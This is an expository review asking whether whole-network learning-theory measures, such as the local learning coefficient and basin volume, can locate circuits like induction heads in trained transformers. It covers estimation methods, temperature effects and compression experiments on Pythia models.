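# Whether global learning-theory quantities can reveal local internal structure in trained neural networks

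## What would it mean for a whole-network measurement to reveal a part?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how models generalise from data. It provides numbers that describe a trained neural network as a whole, such as how many of its parameters the data determine. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which part of the network performs which step of a computation. Connecting the two has a practical purpose. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, point out that people work out mechanisms by hand, one task and one stage of training at a time, whereas a program can repeat a learning-theory measurement throughout training. If the measurements tracked the mechanisms, researchers could use them to detect a new capability while it was forming.

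### Weights, loss and the loss landscape

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how bad these predictions are, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the average loss, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

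Every setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss landscape is the surface whose height at each point is the loss. Training moves downhill and stops somewhere low, where the surface is usually flat in some directions because many changes to the weights leave the loss the same. For example, if two weights affect the output only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the loss. This is called degeneracy, and neural networks have a lot of it.

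### The parts of a transformer

The transformer, the dominant design for language models, keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in, so the vector at any depth is the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers exchange information. Because the layers' contributions are added together, it makes sense to ask what any single part contributed.

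Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks both add to the vector at each position. An attention head moves information between positions. At every position, it computes three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and divides its attention among those positions according to how well they match. It then adds their values, weighted by attention, to the current position's vector. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the information comes from, and values determine what information is moved. An MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. A component is one head or one MLP block, together with its weights. Pythia-1B, an openly released model with about a billion weights, has 16 layers of eight heads and one MLP block each, which makes 144 components.

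"Parts" could be features as well as components. Many researchers look for features rather than studying individual neurons, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure, often a single direction, in the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes on a given input. The structure must be predictive of some concept and affect the behaviour connected with that concept. Some ways of narrowing a learning-theory measurement to one part need a block of weights belonging to that part, which a feature does not have.

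A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The word implies that someone has confirmed the computation by intervening, that is, by changing something inside the network and recording the effect on the output.

### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues found the now-standard example in small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. C followed the earlier B, so C is a good guess for the next token. Two heads in different layers produce this guess.

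When a sequence contains B followed by C and later ends in B, two attention layers can work together to predict C. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about the B before it. An induction head in the second layer computes its keys from these updated vectors. Its query at the final B matches the key at C, because that key encodes B as the preceding token. The head therefore attends to C and raises the probability of C as the next token. A single ordinary attention layer cannot do this, since its heads work in parallel and no key yet contains information about the preceding token.

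Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned the idea into a test that works on a model of any size. They give the model a random sequence of tokens, then repeat the sequence. An induction head is a head that attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). The test is demanding because the ordinary statistics of language don't help predict random tokens.

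They also tested the mechanism by modifying the architecture so that each key could blend the current token with the one before it, which does the job of the previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise show little in-context learning (using earlier tokens to better predict later ones), acquired it.

The most common intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or an average to test how much the predictions depend on it. Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times across 34 transformers. In the small attention-only models, nearly all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. The team did no ablations on its largest models and rated its evidence for them as mostly correlational.

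Ablation has weaknesses too. Its result depends on the value that replaces a component's output, and removing one component can show little if another does the same job. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that a network forms several induction heads whose effects add up, so removing one understates what the group does.

### Numbers for the whole network

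Three quantities from learning theory recur in this literature. Effective dimension is the number of weight directions that the data constrain, not the total number of weights. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) uses a version of it to predict which of several networks will generalise better. Basin volume is the volume of weight space around a solution where the loss stays below a chosen threshold. The learning coefficient, the central quantity of Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT), describes how fast that volume shrinks as the threshold is lowered, and is SLT's measure of effective dimension.

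All three are measures of complexity, and their values can be extreme. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that randomly initialised weights would land in the region around the trained Pythia-31M, a much smaller relative of Pythia-1B, where the predictions stay almost the same. Their estimate was one in a number with 360 million zeros. That figure can be used to rank one network against another, but it gives no information about individual heads.

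In Filan's interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Jesse Hoogland, who directs Timaeus, a research organisation that develops applications of SLT, described the hope that the geometry of the loss landscape holds a lot of information, some of it about the internal structure of models. Ji and colleagues share this interest but point out that geometric measurements cannot by themselves show which computation a change in geometry reflects. For example, the learning coefficient could rise by five between two checkpoints because an induction head formed, because an MLP block memorised some phrases, or because both happened while a third component became less constrained.

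### Two meanings of "local"

In practice, researchers estimate a version of the learning coefficient called the local learning coefficient, or LLC, whose name is easy to misunderstand. "Local" here means near one point in weight space. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *The Local Learning Coefficient* to distinguish the LLC, which covers only a small ball around one trained solution, from Watanabe's original coefficient, which covers the entire space of possible weights. Scherlis and Belrose use "local" in the same sense in their term "local volume".

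In interpretability, "local" more naturally means belonging to one part of the network, such as a head or a circuit. The LLC is not local in this sense, because every weight in the network can move within the small ball, and the result is a single number for all of them. In the interview, Hoogland describes it as measuring how much structure there is "in the model as a whole".

A researcher can make the LLC local in both senses by freezing every weight outside a chosen component and letting only that component's weights vary. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a refined LLC, or rLLC. The paper also refines the LLC by data, for example by measuring the loss on computer code instead of general text. With data refinement alone, all the weights remain free, so the number still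 describes the whole network. With weight refinement, the number does describe a part, but the researcher has chosen that part's boundary beforehand. The loss is also still that of the complete network, so the number depends on both what the component contains and what the rest of the network does with its output.

### Four grades of success

Claims that a global quantity "reveals internal structure" range from modest to very ambitious. Four grades cover them, and each needs its own evidence.

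The most modest claim is about **timing**, that the measurement shows when structure forms. A single number for the whole network can do this if its trend changes at the checkpoints where a circuit appears. Supporting the claim requires a separate measurement of the circuit at the same checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues scored every head for prefix matching throughout training and found that induction heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison with the LLC in a small two-layer language model. One stage of the LLC curve coincided with the formation of previous-token heads, and the next with that of induction heads.

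A whole-network measurement can match the timing of a part's formation more easily than it seems, for two reasons. First, the ordinary training loss is a whole-network measurement that takes no extra computation to record, and it already shows a bump in the window when Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form. To add anything, a geometric quantity has to pick up transitions that the loss curve misses or blurs. Second, the change in the measurement and the formation of the part may share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may be learning to combine layers in general at that moment, with induction heads as only one of the consequences. They also had just 15 points in time for their large models, which makes a coincidence less surprising.

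**Location** means identifying which parts, from a list chosen in advance, carry out a given computation. The listed parts are nearly always the architecture's own heads and MLP blocks. Evidence for location requires an independent ranking of the same components by intervention, with joint ablations where duplicates are likely. It must also cover components that play no role in the computation, because a quantity that rises in every component during training will appear to fit whichever head one examines. Location does not require timing. Ji and colleagues ask separately whether geometry ranks components correctly at one checkpoint and whether it changes when their causal roles change, and a method could pass either test and fail the other.

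**Function** means showing what the part computes, such as that a certain second-layer head completes repeated sequences, and not only that the head matters. A claim of this grade should predict how the part will behave on particular inputs, which an experimenter can then check by intervening. Wang and colleagues partly achieved this. Two induction heads in their model had almost the same rLLC on general text, but one scored clearly higher on code. When they ablated each head in turn, that head mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. This identifies the material the head works on but not its algorithm, prefix matching followed by copying, which they knew from earlier work on circuits.

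**Discovery** means finding the parts without being given them. A discovery method would take a trained network and some data and return a set of weights or directions that form a real unit of computation, whether or not they match a head. Discovery needs the strongest evidence, because almost any procedure will return something. Barez and colleagues list suitable tests: removing the proposed part should damage the behaviour (necessity), keeping it while replacing everything else should preserve much of the behaviour (sufficiency), and removing it should leave other behaviours largely unaffected (specificity). They also ask for comparison with random sets of components of the same size, and for repetition with different random seeds. A sensible first trial would use a two-layer model where the answer is known, and check whether the method recovers the previous-token head and the induction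 head as a unit without being given them.

### Why the mechanism should come first

At every grade, the most convincing result is agreement with a mechanism that researchers had already established by intervention, without using the geometry. Otherwise the argument can easily be circular. Elhage and colleagues faced a small version of this problem. They chose their induction heads partly because those heads took an unusual amount of input from one earlier head, then examined that same connection to test their theory. They argued that this selection guaranteed only that the connection would be strong, not that it would match identical tokens, as they found it did. Someone who uses an rLLC to choose interesting heads and then reports that these heads have interesting rLLCs cannot make a similar argument.

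Ji and colleagues designed their study around this requirement. They chose bracket matching, which has a known algorithm and exact values for every intermediate quantity. They identified the circuit in Pythia-1B by standard interpretability methods before comparing it with any geometry.

Interventions are still an imperfect standard. Barez and colleagues note that mechanistic accounts are often incomplete, and that strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to show when a network can produce the same output in several ways. A geometric measurement that conflicts with a published circuit could therefore sometimes be correct.

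The two kinds of evidence also overlap. Ablation disturbs a component's output and the rLLC disturbs its weights, but both measure how much the network's predictions or loss change as a result. A head that nothing downstream uses will score low on both, so some agreement between ablation scores and geometry follows from how the two are measured. Beyond ablation scores, an identified mechanism includes where each head attends, what it passes on, and which later component uses that output. To support a claim about function or discovery, the geometry has to match those details.

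## What do effective dimension, basin volume and the learning coefficient measure?

All three quantities measure how much a network's weights can change before the loss rises. They differ in how large a rise they allow and in how they treat directions where the loss is nearly flat. The oldest approach uses the curvature of the loss at a minimum.

### Curvature and the effective number of parameters

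The loss has no slope at a minimum, so the effect of a small step depends on curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue μ is the curvature in the corresponding direction. A step of length s in that direction raises the loss by about ½μs². In a model with three weights and curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the most curved direction, 0.005 in the middle one and 0.00005 in the flattest.

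The Fisher information, F, is a closely related matrix that doesn't depend on the correct answers. It describes how quickly the network's predicted probabilities change as its parameters change. The size of this change is measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. After a small step Δ in the parameters, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. F equals the Hessian if the network's predictions match the true distribution of the data, but otherwise the two can differ. For example, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues when training has stopped somewhere other than a minimum, while F never has them.

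In the early 1990s the physicist David MacKay turned curvatures into a count of parameters. His method compares the pull of the data in each direction with the pull of a prior, which is a preference for small weights that applies before any data arrive. If α is the strength of the prior, on the same scale as the curvature, then a direction with curvature μ counts as

μ / (μ + α)

and the effective number of parameters is the sum over all directions. A steep direction counts as almost 1 and a flat one as almost 0. With α = 1, the three directions in the example count as 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, which makes 1.5 effective parameters. With α = 0.01 the total is 2.49. This is the version of effective dimension in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, and its value always depends on the choice of α.

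Curvature has two weaknesses as a measure of complexity. One is that a weight can have zero curvature and still affect the loss. If the loss is w⁴, its second derivative at zero is zero, so w adds nothing to MacKay's count, even though moving w away from zero raises the loss.

The other weakness is that curvature can change when the network's function doesn't. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights and biases going into a layer of these units and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. But it divides the curvature along the incoming weights by four and multiplies it by four along the outgoing weights. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, give this symmetry as a reason to distrust Hessian-based measures of flatness.

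### Defining the learning coefficient by volume

Singular learning theory counts low-loss weights instead of taking second derivatives. Take a minimum w₀ and a small ball of weights around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is less than ε above its value at w₀. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks, and under fairly general conditions Watanabe proved that it does so in the form

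V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m = 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume is proportional to ε^λ. Lau and colleagues also express λ in bits. Each time the tolerance ε halves, specifying a set of weights that meets it takes λ more bits.

The small examples below with two weights, u and v, use the square where both lie between −1 and 1.

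| Loss | Shape of the low-loss region | V(ε) | V at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | interval | 2ε^(1/2) | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | interval | 2ε^(1/4) | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| u² + v² | disc | πε | 0.0003 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | strip | about 4ε^(1/2) | 0.04 | 1/2 |
| u²v² | cross | 4ε^(1/2) + 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 0.22 | 1/2 (m = 2) |

A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as ε falls, so more of it remains near the minimum. The weight in w⁴ adds half as much to λ as the weight in w², whereas MacKay's formula would count it as zero. In (u + v)², only the sum of the weights affects the loss, so the strip gets narrower but no shorter as ε falls, and λ is the same as for w².

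The loss u²v² arises in a two-layer network with a single unit that maps an input x to uvx, when the correct output is always zero. Either weight can take any value if the other is close enough to zero, so the low-loss region is a cross along both axes. The arms of the cross widen towards the centre, which produces the extra logarithm. Every second derivative is zero at the centre, so the Hessian there contains no information about this shape.

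For more complicated losses, the calculation uses Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities. The theorem guarantees that some change of coordinates turns the loss, near any minimum, into a product of even powers such as u^(2k). The change also rescales volume by a factor that behaves like a product of powers such as u^h. Each coordinate then has a ratio (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. For w⁴, k is 2 and h is 0, so λ = 1/4. For u² + v², substituting v = us turns the loss into u²(1 + s²), with a volume factor of u. Here k and h are both 1, so λ = 2/2 = 1, which matches the area of the disc.

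### Why ordinary models have λ = d/2

Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always produce different functions and the Fisher information has no zero eigenvalues. Around a minimum of a regular model with d weights, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid. Its half-width in a direction with curvature μ is √(2ε/μ). The product of the d half-widths is ε^(d/2) times a constant. The curvatures affect only the constant, so λ is always d/2. The three-weight model above therefore has λ = 1.5, and this would not change if all three curvatures were 100.

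This makes 2λ a natural count of effective dimensions. It equals the number of weights, d, in a regular model and is lower in a singular one, where many weight settings give the same function. Neural networks are singular, so their λ can be far below d/2 and can differ between two solutions of the same network.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity relative to a particular architecture, so a network with a low value may still have learned a complicated algorithm. Lau and colleagues constructed an example with one weight, w. The model's output is w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a complicated one, such as the identity function and a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes the identity and λ is 1/2. At w = 0 it computes the lookup table and λ is only 1/16, because w⁸ stays tiny over a wide range around zero. They regard the example as contrived and suspect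 that the weights in real networks behave more like source code than like a tuning knob. Nobody has proved this, so a low learning coefficient alone doesn't show that a circuit is simple.

### The free energy formula

The learning coefficient matters in statistics because it determines which solutions Bayesian learning prefers. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on a single set of weights. It spreads probability over all of them according to the prior and to how well each one fits the data. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the total weight of evidence in it:

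F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss on them and φ is the prior. A region with lower free energy receives more probability. For a small region around a minimum w₀, the leading terms are

F ≈ nL(w₀) + λ log n

The second term follows from volume scaling. With n examples, the factor exp(−nL) makes weights very improbable if their loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. The weights that remain plausible occupy a volume of about (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log n.

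The formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and complexity that shifts towards accuracy as data accumulate. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.30 and λ = 50, and solution B has a loss of 0.29 and λ = 60. B's first term is smaller by 0.01n and its second is larger by 10 log n, so a Bayesian learner favours A below about 9,100 examples and B above that. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) interprets the same expression as the length of a message, in which λ log n is the length needed to describe the weights and nL is the length needed to encode the data with them.

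These results are theorems about Bayesian learning. Developers train networks by gradient descent, and there the evidence for a similar trade-off is experimental.

### Volume at one threshold and the scaling exponent

Basin volume and the learning coefficient come from the same function V(ε), but they can rank networks differently. Basin volume is the value of V at one chosen ε, so it depends on the constant c as well as the exponent. The learning coefficient depends only on how V behaves as ε goes to zero.

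For example, the loss w² has a larger basin than 10⁸w⁴ at a threshold of 0.01, where their low-loss intervals are 0.2 and about 0.006 wide. At a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, the order reverses, with widths of 0.00002 and about 0.00006. The learning coefficients, 1/2 and 1/4, correctly describe the limit as the threshold approaches zero. But the volume is more useful to someone who only cares about changes in loss of around 0.01.

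Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves the learning coefficient λ unchanged, including the ReLU rescaling that changes curvature. Such a change can multiply the volume of a small region by a bounded factor, which affects the volume at every threshold but not the exponent. λ stays the same because it depends only on the exponent and ignores the constant.

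### Estimating basin volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose estimate volume at a fixed threshold without using the learning coefficient. They mostly measure the KL divergence from the trained network's own predictions, rather than the loss, and set the threshold at 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They pick random directions from the trained weights and search along each for the distance r at which the divergence crosses the threshold. In a space of N dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions.

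That average is very hard to estimate when N is in the millions. Because r is raised to such a high power, a few unusually long directions account for almost all the volume, and a random direction practically never points along them. In an ellipsoid where half the axes have radius 1 and half have radius 100, a random direction meets the surface at a distance of about 1.4, because it mixes all the axes and the short ones limit its length. A ball with the same volume would have a radius of 10. In 30 million dimensions, using 1.4 instead of 10 makes the volume too small by more than 25 million orders of magnitude.

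Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flat directions more often and then correcting for the oversampling. In a large network, they identify flat directions using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a popular training algorithm, already stores. This type of estimator is very unlikely to be far too high, so they can treat a larger estimate as more accurate. In a small network with 4,810 weights, using only the diagonal of the Hessian worked much better than using all of it. They found this surprising and could not fully explain it.

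They also weight the volume by the probability distribution used to initialise the network's weights, because plain volume can be infinite. In their network for recognising handwritten digits, some pixels were blank in every test image, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value.

With this method, the volume around Pythia-31M fell during training, as one would expect if the network was accumulating information. Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image classifiers, one normally and one with an added incentive to do badly on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the second generalised worse and had a smaller volume. The volumes differed even when measured on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved almost identically. So volume can reveal a hidden difference between networks, but Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their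 estimates are to the true volumes.

### How the LLC estimator works

Measuring λ from its definition would require accurate volumes at a series of ever smaller thresholds. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights move randomly around the trained solution, under a force that pushes them toward low loss, and record how far the loss rises on average.

The random wandering should follow a probability distribution called the localized posterior:

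p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²)

The first term in the exponent makes high-loss weights unlikely. Its strength is nβ, where β is the inverse temperature, so a large β keeps the loss close to its local minimum. The second term pulls the weights back toward the trained solution w₀, like a spring with stiffness γ.

Drawing samples from this distribution exactly is impossible in a large network, so the estimator uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting at w₀, each step changes the weights by

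Δw = −(η/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w₀)] + noise

The gradient ∇L comes from a small random batch of data, which keeps the cost of a step close to that of an ordinary training step. The noise is Gaussian with variance η in every weight, and η is the step size. After the loss has stopped climbing, the program averages it over the remaining steps. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss − L(w₀))

Volume scaling also explains the factor of nβ. If the volume of weights with excess loss below E is proportional to E^λ, then the density of volume at excess loss E is proportional to E^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this density by exp(−nβE), which gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore recovers λ. This argument leaves out the spring and any logarithmic factor.

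Each of the three settings has its own problems. For β, Watanabe proved that 1/log n gives the right answer on average as the dataset grows, if the weights stay inside a fixed region. Lau and colleagues replace the fixed region with the spring, and the theorem is only conjectured to hold in that case. Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates at 1/log n for the Pythia models, and set nβ to 30 instead.

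If γ is too small, the weights can drift into a region where the loss is lower than at w₀, and the estimate can become negative. If γ is too large, the pull toward w₀ overwhelms the gradient and the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 when a chain has problems, while Urdshals and colleagues used 300.

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important of the three. If it is too small, the weights don't travel far enough in the available steps and the estimate is too low, while too large a step size makes the sampler unstable, and the estimate is too high or the run crashes. They suggest checking that the loss is flat by the end of the run, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. They also use the acceptance test from an older, exact sampling algorithm to measure how much numerical error each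 step introduces, and tune the step size until the average acceptance probability is between 0.9 and 0.95.

The same procedure gives a component's rLLC when only that component's weights can move.

### The estimate depends on temperature

When the loss is exactly quadratic, one can calculate what the estimator should return without running it. Write x for the displacement from w₀ along a direction with curvature μ. The loss rises by ½μx², and the localized posterior in that direction is proportional to

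exp(−½(nβμ + γ)x²)

This is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβμ + γ), so the average rise in loss is ½μ/(nβμ + γ). Multiplying by nβ, dividing top and bottom by γ, and adding up the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ tμ/(1 + tμ), where t = nβ/γ

On a quadratic loss, the LLC estimator gives half of MacKay's effective number of parameters, an older curvature measure. The spring acts as the prior, with strength 1/t.

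The true learning coefficient of the three-weight model with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01 is 1.5. The estimate comes close to it only when t is large:

| t | Share counted, μ = 100 | Share counted, μ = 1 | Share counted, μ = 0.01 | Estimate (half the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.750 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 1.245 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.495 |

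A direction contributes half its full share when its curvature equals 1/t, and much flatter directions hardly contribute. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, which gives t = 0.1. If the loss around a Pythia model were quadratic, their estimate would mainly count directions with a curvature of 10 or more.

In this example the spring causes the whole effect. With γ = 0, every direction would count fully and the estimate would be 1.5 at any temperature. But a real loss can also have different shapes at different scales, for example resembling w⁴ far from the minimum and w² close to it. The estimate would then be about 1/4 at high temperature, where the sampler mostly visits the outer region, and about 1/2 at low temperature, whether or not there is a spring.

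Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, analyze this theoretically for models of sequences such as text. They break the data distribution into patterns of larger and smaller amplitude, and show that LLC estimates are insensitive to patterns below a threshold. The estimate therefore describes the loss landscape of a simplified dataset that contains only the stronger patterns. Changing the inverse temperature, which they call a "resolution dial", changes which patterns affect the estimate. So a circuit that handles a weak pattern could be real and still have no effect on the LLC at the chosen temperature.

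### Checks against known values

To test the estimator, researchers need models whose true learning coefficient they can calculate. The largest such models are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinear step in between. The series is equivalent to a single matrix, so the function is simple, but many combinations of weight matrices produce the same function, which makes the loss landscape highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for the learning coefficients of these networks.

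Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of these networks at random, with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and compared the estimates with Aoyagi's formula. The two agreed closely at every size. They still agreed when the team trained the networks with gradient descent and measured at the trained weights, as one would in practice.

This test has a gap because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest learning coefficient among all the optimal weight settings, whereas the estimator measures the coefficient at one particular setting. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the formula therefore gives only a lower bound on the correct value in Lau and colleagues' experiments. Their own benchmark uses points where the exact local value is available. Some are the most degenerate points, where Aoyagi's minimum applies, in networks of up to 100 million weights. Others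 are more typical points, where the exact calculation takes so much compute that the benchmark is limited to networks of about 10,000 weights.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tried five sampling algorithms. All five could produce estimates that were correct on average at some step size, but at those step sizes a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged. Two versions that adapt the step size to each weight were accurate over a wider range. They were also better at ranking networks correctly, which matters more than the absolute value when comparing checkpoints. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, partly because it fails obviously when the step size is too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a wrong but plausible number.

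Plain SGLD was accurate at typical points but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated λ at typical points, though with less scatter. So part of the difference in estimated λ between two networks could come from sampling error that varies with degeneracy.

None of these results has a theoretical guarantee. Existing proofs that SGLD samples correctly assume strong limits on how fast the gradient can grow away from a minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate these limits, because the loss is a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers. They describe why local sampling works as an open problem.

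The checks are weaker for networks with nonlinear units. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with an exact but slower sampler in a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, and got nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. They also rescaled neighbouring layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, without changing the function, and the estimate stayed the same. However, they had to adjust the sampler by hand to match each rescaling, which would not be possible in a network where the relevant symmetries are unknown. Both tests show that the estimator is consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong. Furman and Lau say that its accuracy in nonlinear networks will stay unsettled until mathematicians can derive more of the true values.

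Another approach is to check whether estimates move in a sensible direction. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (which carries part of each training step over into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, which all tend to improve generalisation, all lowered the LLC. Most of these runs reached zero training loss, so comparing their losses would not have distinguished them.

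### Compressibility in the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the LLC in language models by comparing it with compression. If the weights can change a lot without raising the loss much, rounding them should do little damage. This rounding, called quantization, restricts each weight to a fixed number of evenly spaced values, and fewer values means more compression.

The expected relationship follows from volume. Rounding moves the weights somewhere within a small cell, and for the loss to stay within a tolerance ε the cell should fit inside the low-loss region. Setting the volume of the cell equal to V(ε) gives a minimum of roughly

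(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight, where d is the number of weights. Equal volume doesn't guarantee that the cell actually fits, so Urdshals and colleagues present this as an informal argument. They also prove a more rigorous result about the length of the shortest message that describes both a model and its data, in which λ again appears as the coefficient of log n.

The experiment used checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and measured the smallest number of rounding values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more values. Within each model, a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation over a large part of training (R² ≥ 0.98), though the fits leave out some checkpoints that didn't lie on the line.

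This correlation is good evidence that the estimates track something real in transformers, but it is less impressive than it looks because both the LLC and the number of rounding values mostly rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the number of values against the training step, and the curves looked similar to those against the LLC. Any other quantity that grows steadily during training might have correlated well too. A stronger test would compare models at the same stage of training whose LLCs differ for some other reason.

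The experiment supports the trend the formula predicts, but the formula also fails to predict the amount of compression. For a model with 31 million weights, an LLC of 300 and a tolerance of 0.5, it gives about one hundred-thousandth of a bit per weight, and no practical rounding scheme comes close to that. The formula leaves out constant terms that matter at such a large tolerance, and the LLC estimate may be much too low.

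Other kinds of compression gave mixed results. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly followed the LLC, although the relationship levelled off late in the training of the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight's size also behaved as expected, but adding the same amount of noise to every weight gave more complicated results. Urdshals and colleagues also removed whole attention heads at random and retrained the models briefly, but the resulting curves were too irregular for them to compare with the LLC. Only this method removed entire components, so the success with rounding doesn't show that the LLC predicts how much a network depends on its heads.

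### What remains unknown for transformers

The learning coefficient is defined for a minimum w₀, but the weights of a trained language model may not be at one. Training usually stops while the loss is still falling slowly, so SGLD can find lower loss nearby and return a negative estimate. Chen and Murfet's analysis suggests that estimates can still be reliable because the sampler is only sensitive to the stronger patterns in the data. Weights that are not optimal for the real data can behave like a minimum for a simplified version containing only those patterns. Pulling the sampler more strongly toward w₀ also helps prevent negative estimates, but it hides more of the flat directions.

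Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of any large transformer, and exact values are hard to find even for much simpler models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on the coefficient at certain highly degenerate points of networks with a single hidden layer. The bound is half the rank of the Fisher information (the number of directions with nonzero curvature) plus an amount for hidden units that the data don't require. Those extra units have no curvature at such a point, but they can still add to λ, much as u and v do in the loss u²v². The bound equals the known exact value in some cases and is higher in others.

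The available numbers for transformers also seem implausible. Urdshals and colleagues report estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, and they list these unrealistic values among the serious problems with current practice. By contrast, when Scherlis and Belrose varied the threshold for Pythia-31M, the volume scaled with an exponent of about half the number of weights, or 15 million, as it would in a regular model. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because the first uses the loss and a stiff spring, while the second uses KL divergence and the distribution of initial weights. But the gap is so large that neither figure can be taken as a literal count of the parameters a language model uses.

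Urdshals and colleagues respond by comparing checkpoints of a single model while holding the sampler's settings constant. They assume that any bias is then similar enough at each checkpoint not to distort the comparison. The computation required limits how thoroughly anyone can test this assumption on large models, since one estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about three and a half hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip.

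## Why might the shape of the loss carry information about a network's parts?

Measurements of a whole network might carry information about its parts because of degeneracy: some changes to the weights leave the network's function unchanged, and which changes do so depends on how the network computes that function.

### How structure creates freedom

Suppose one module of a network computes some intermediate values and another module reads them. If the first module encoded the values differently and the second decoded them to match, the output would stay the same. Every attention head has this freedom internally. One matrix turns the incoming vector into a value, another turns the value into the head's output, and only the product of the two matrices matters. In Pythia-1B, a value is a list of 256 numbers. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible 256 × 256 matrix, and the other by its inverse,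 leaves the head's output unchanged. The head's weights can therefore move in 65,536 independent directions without changing the loss.

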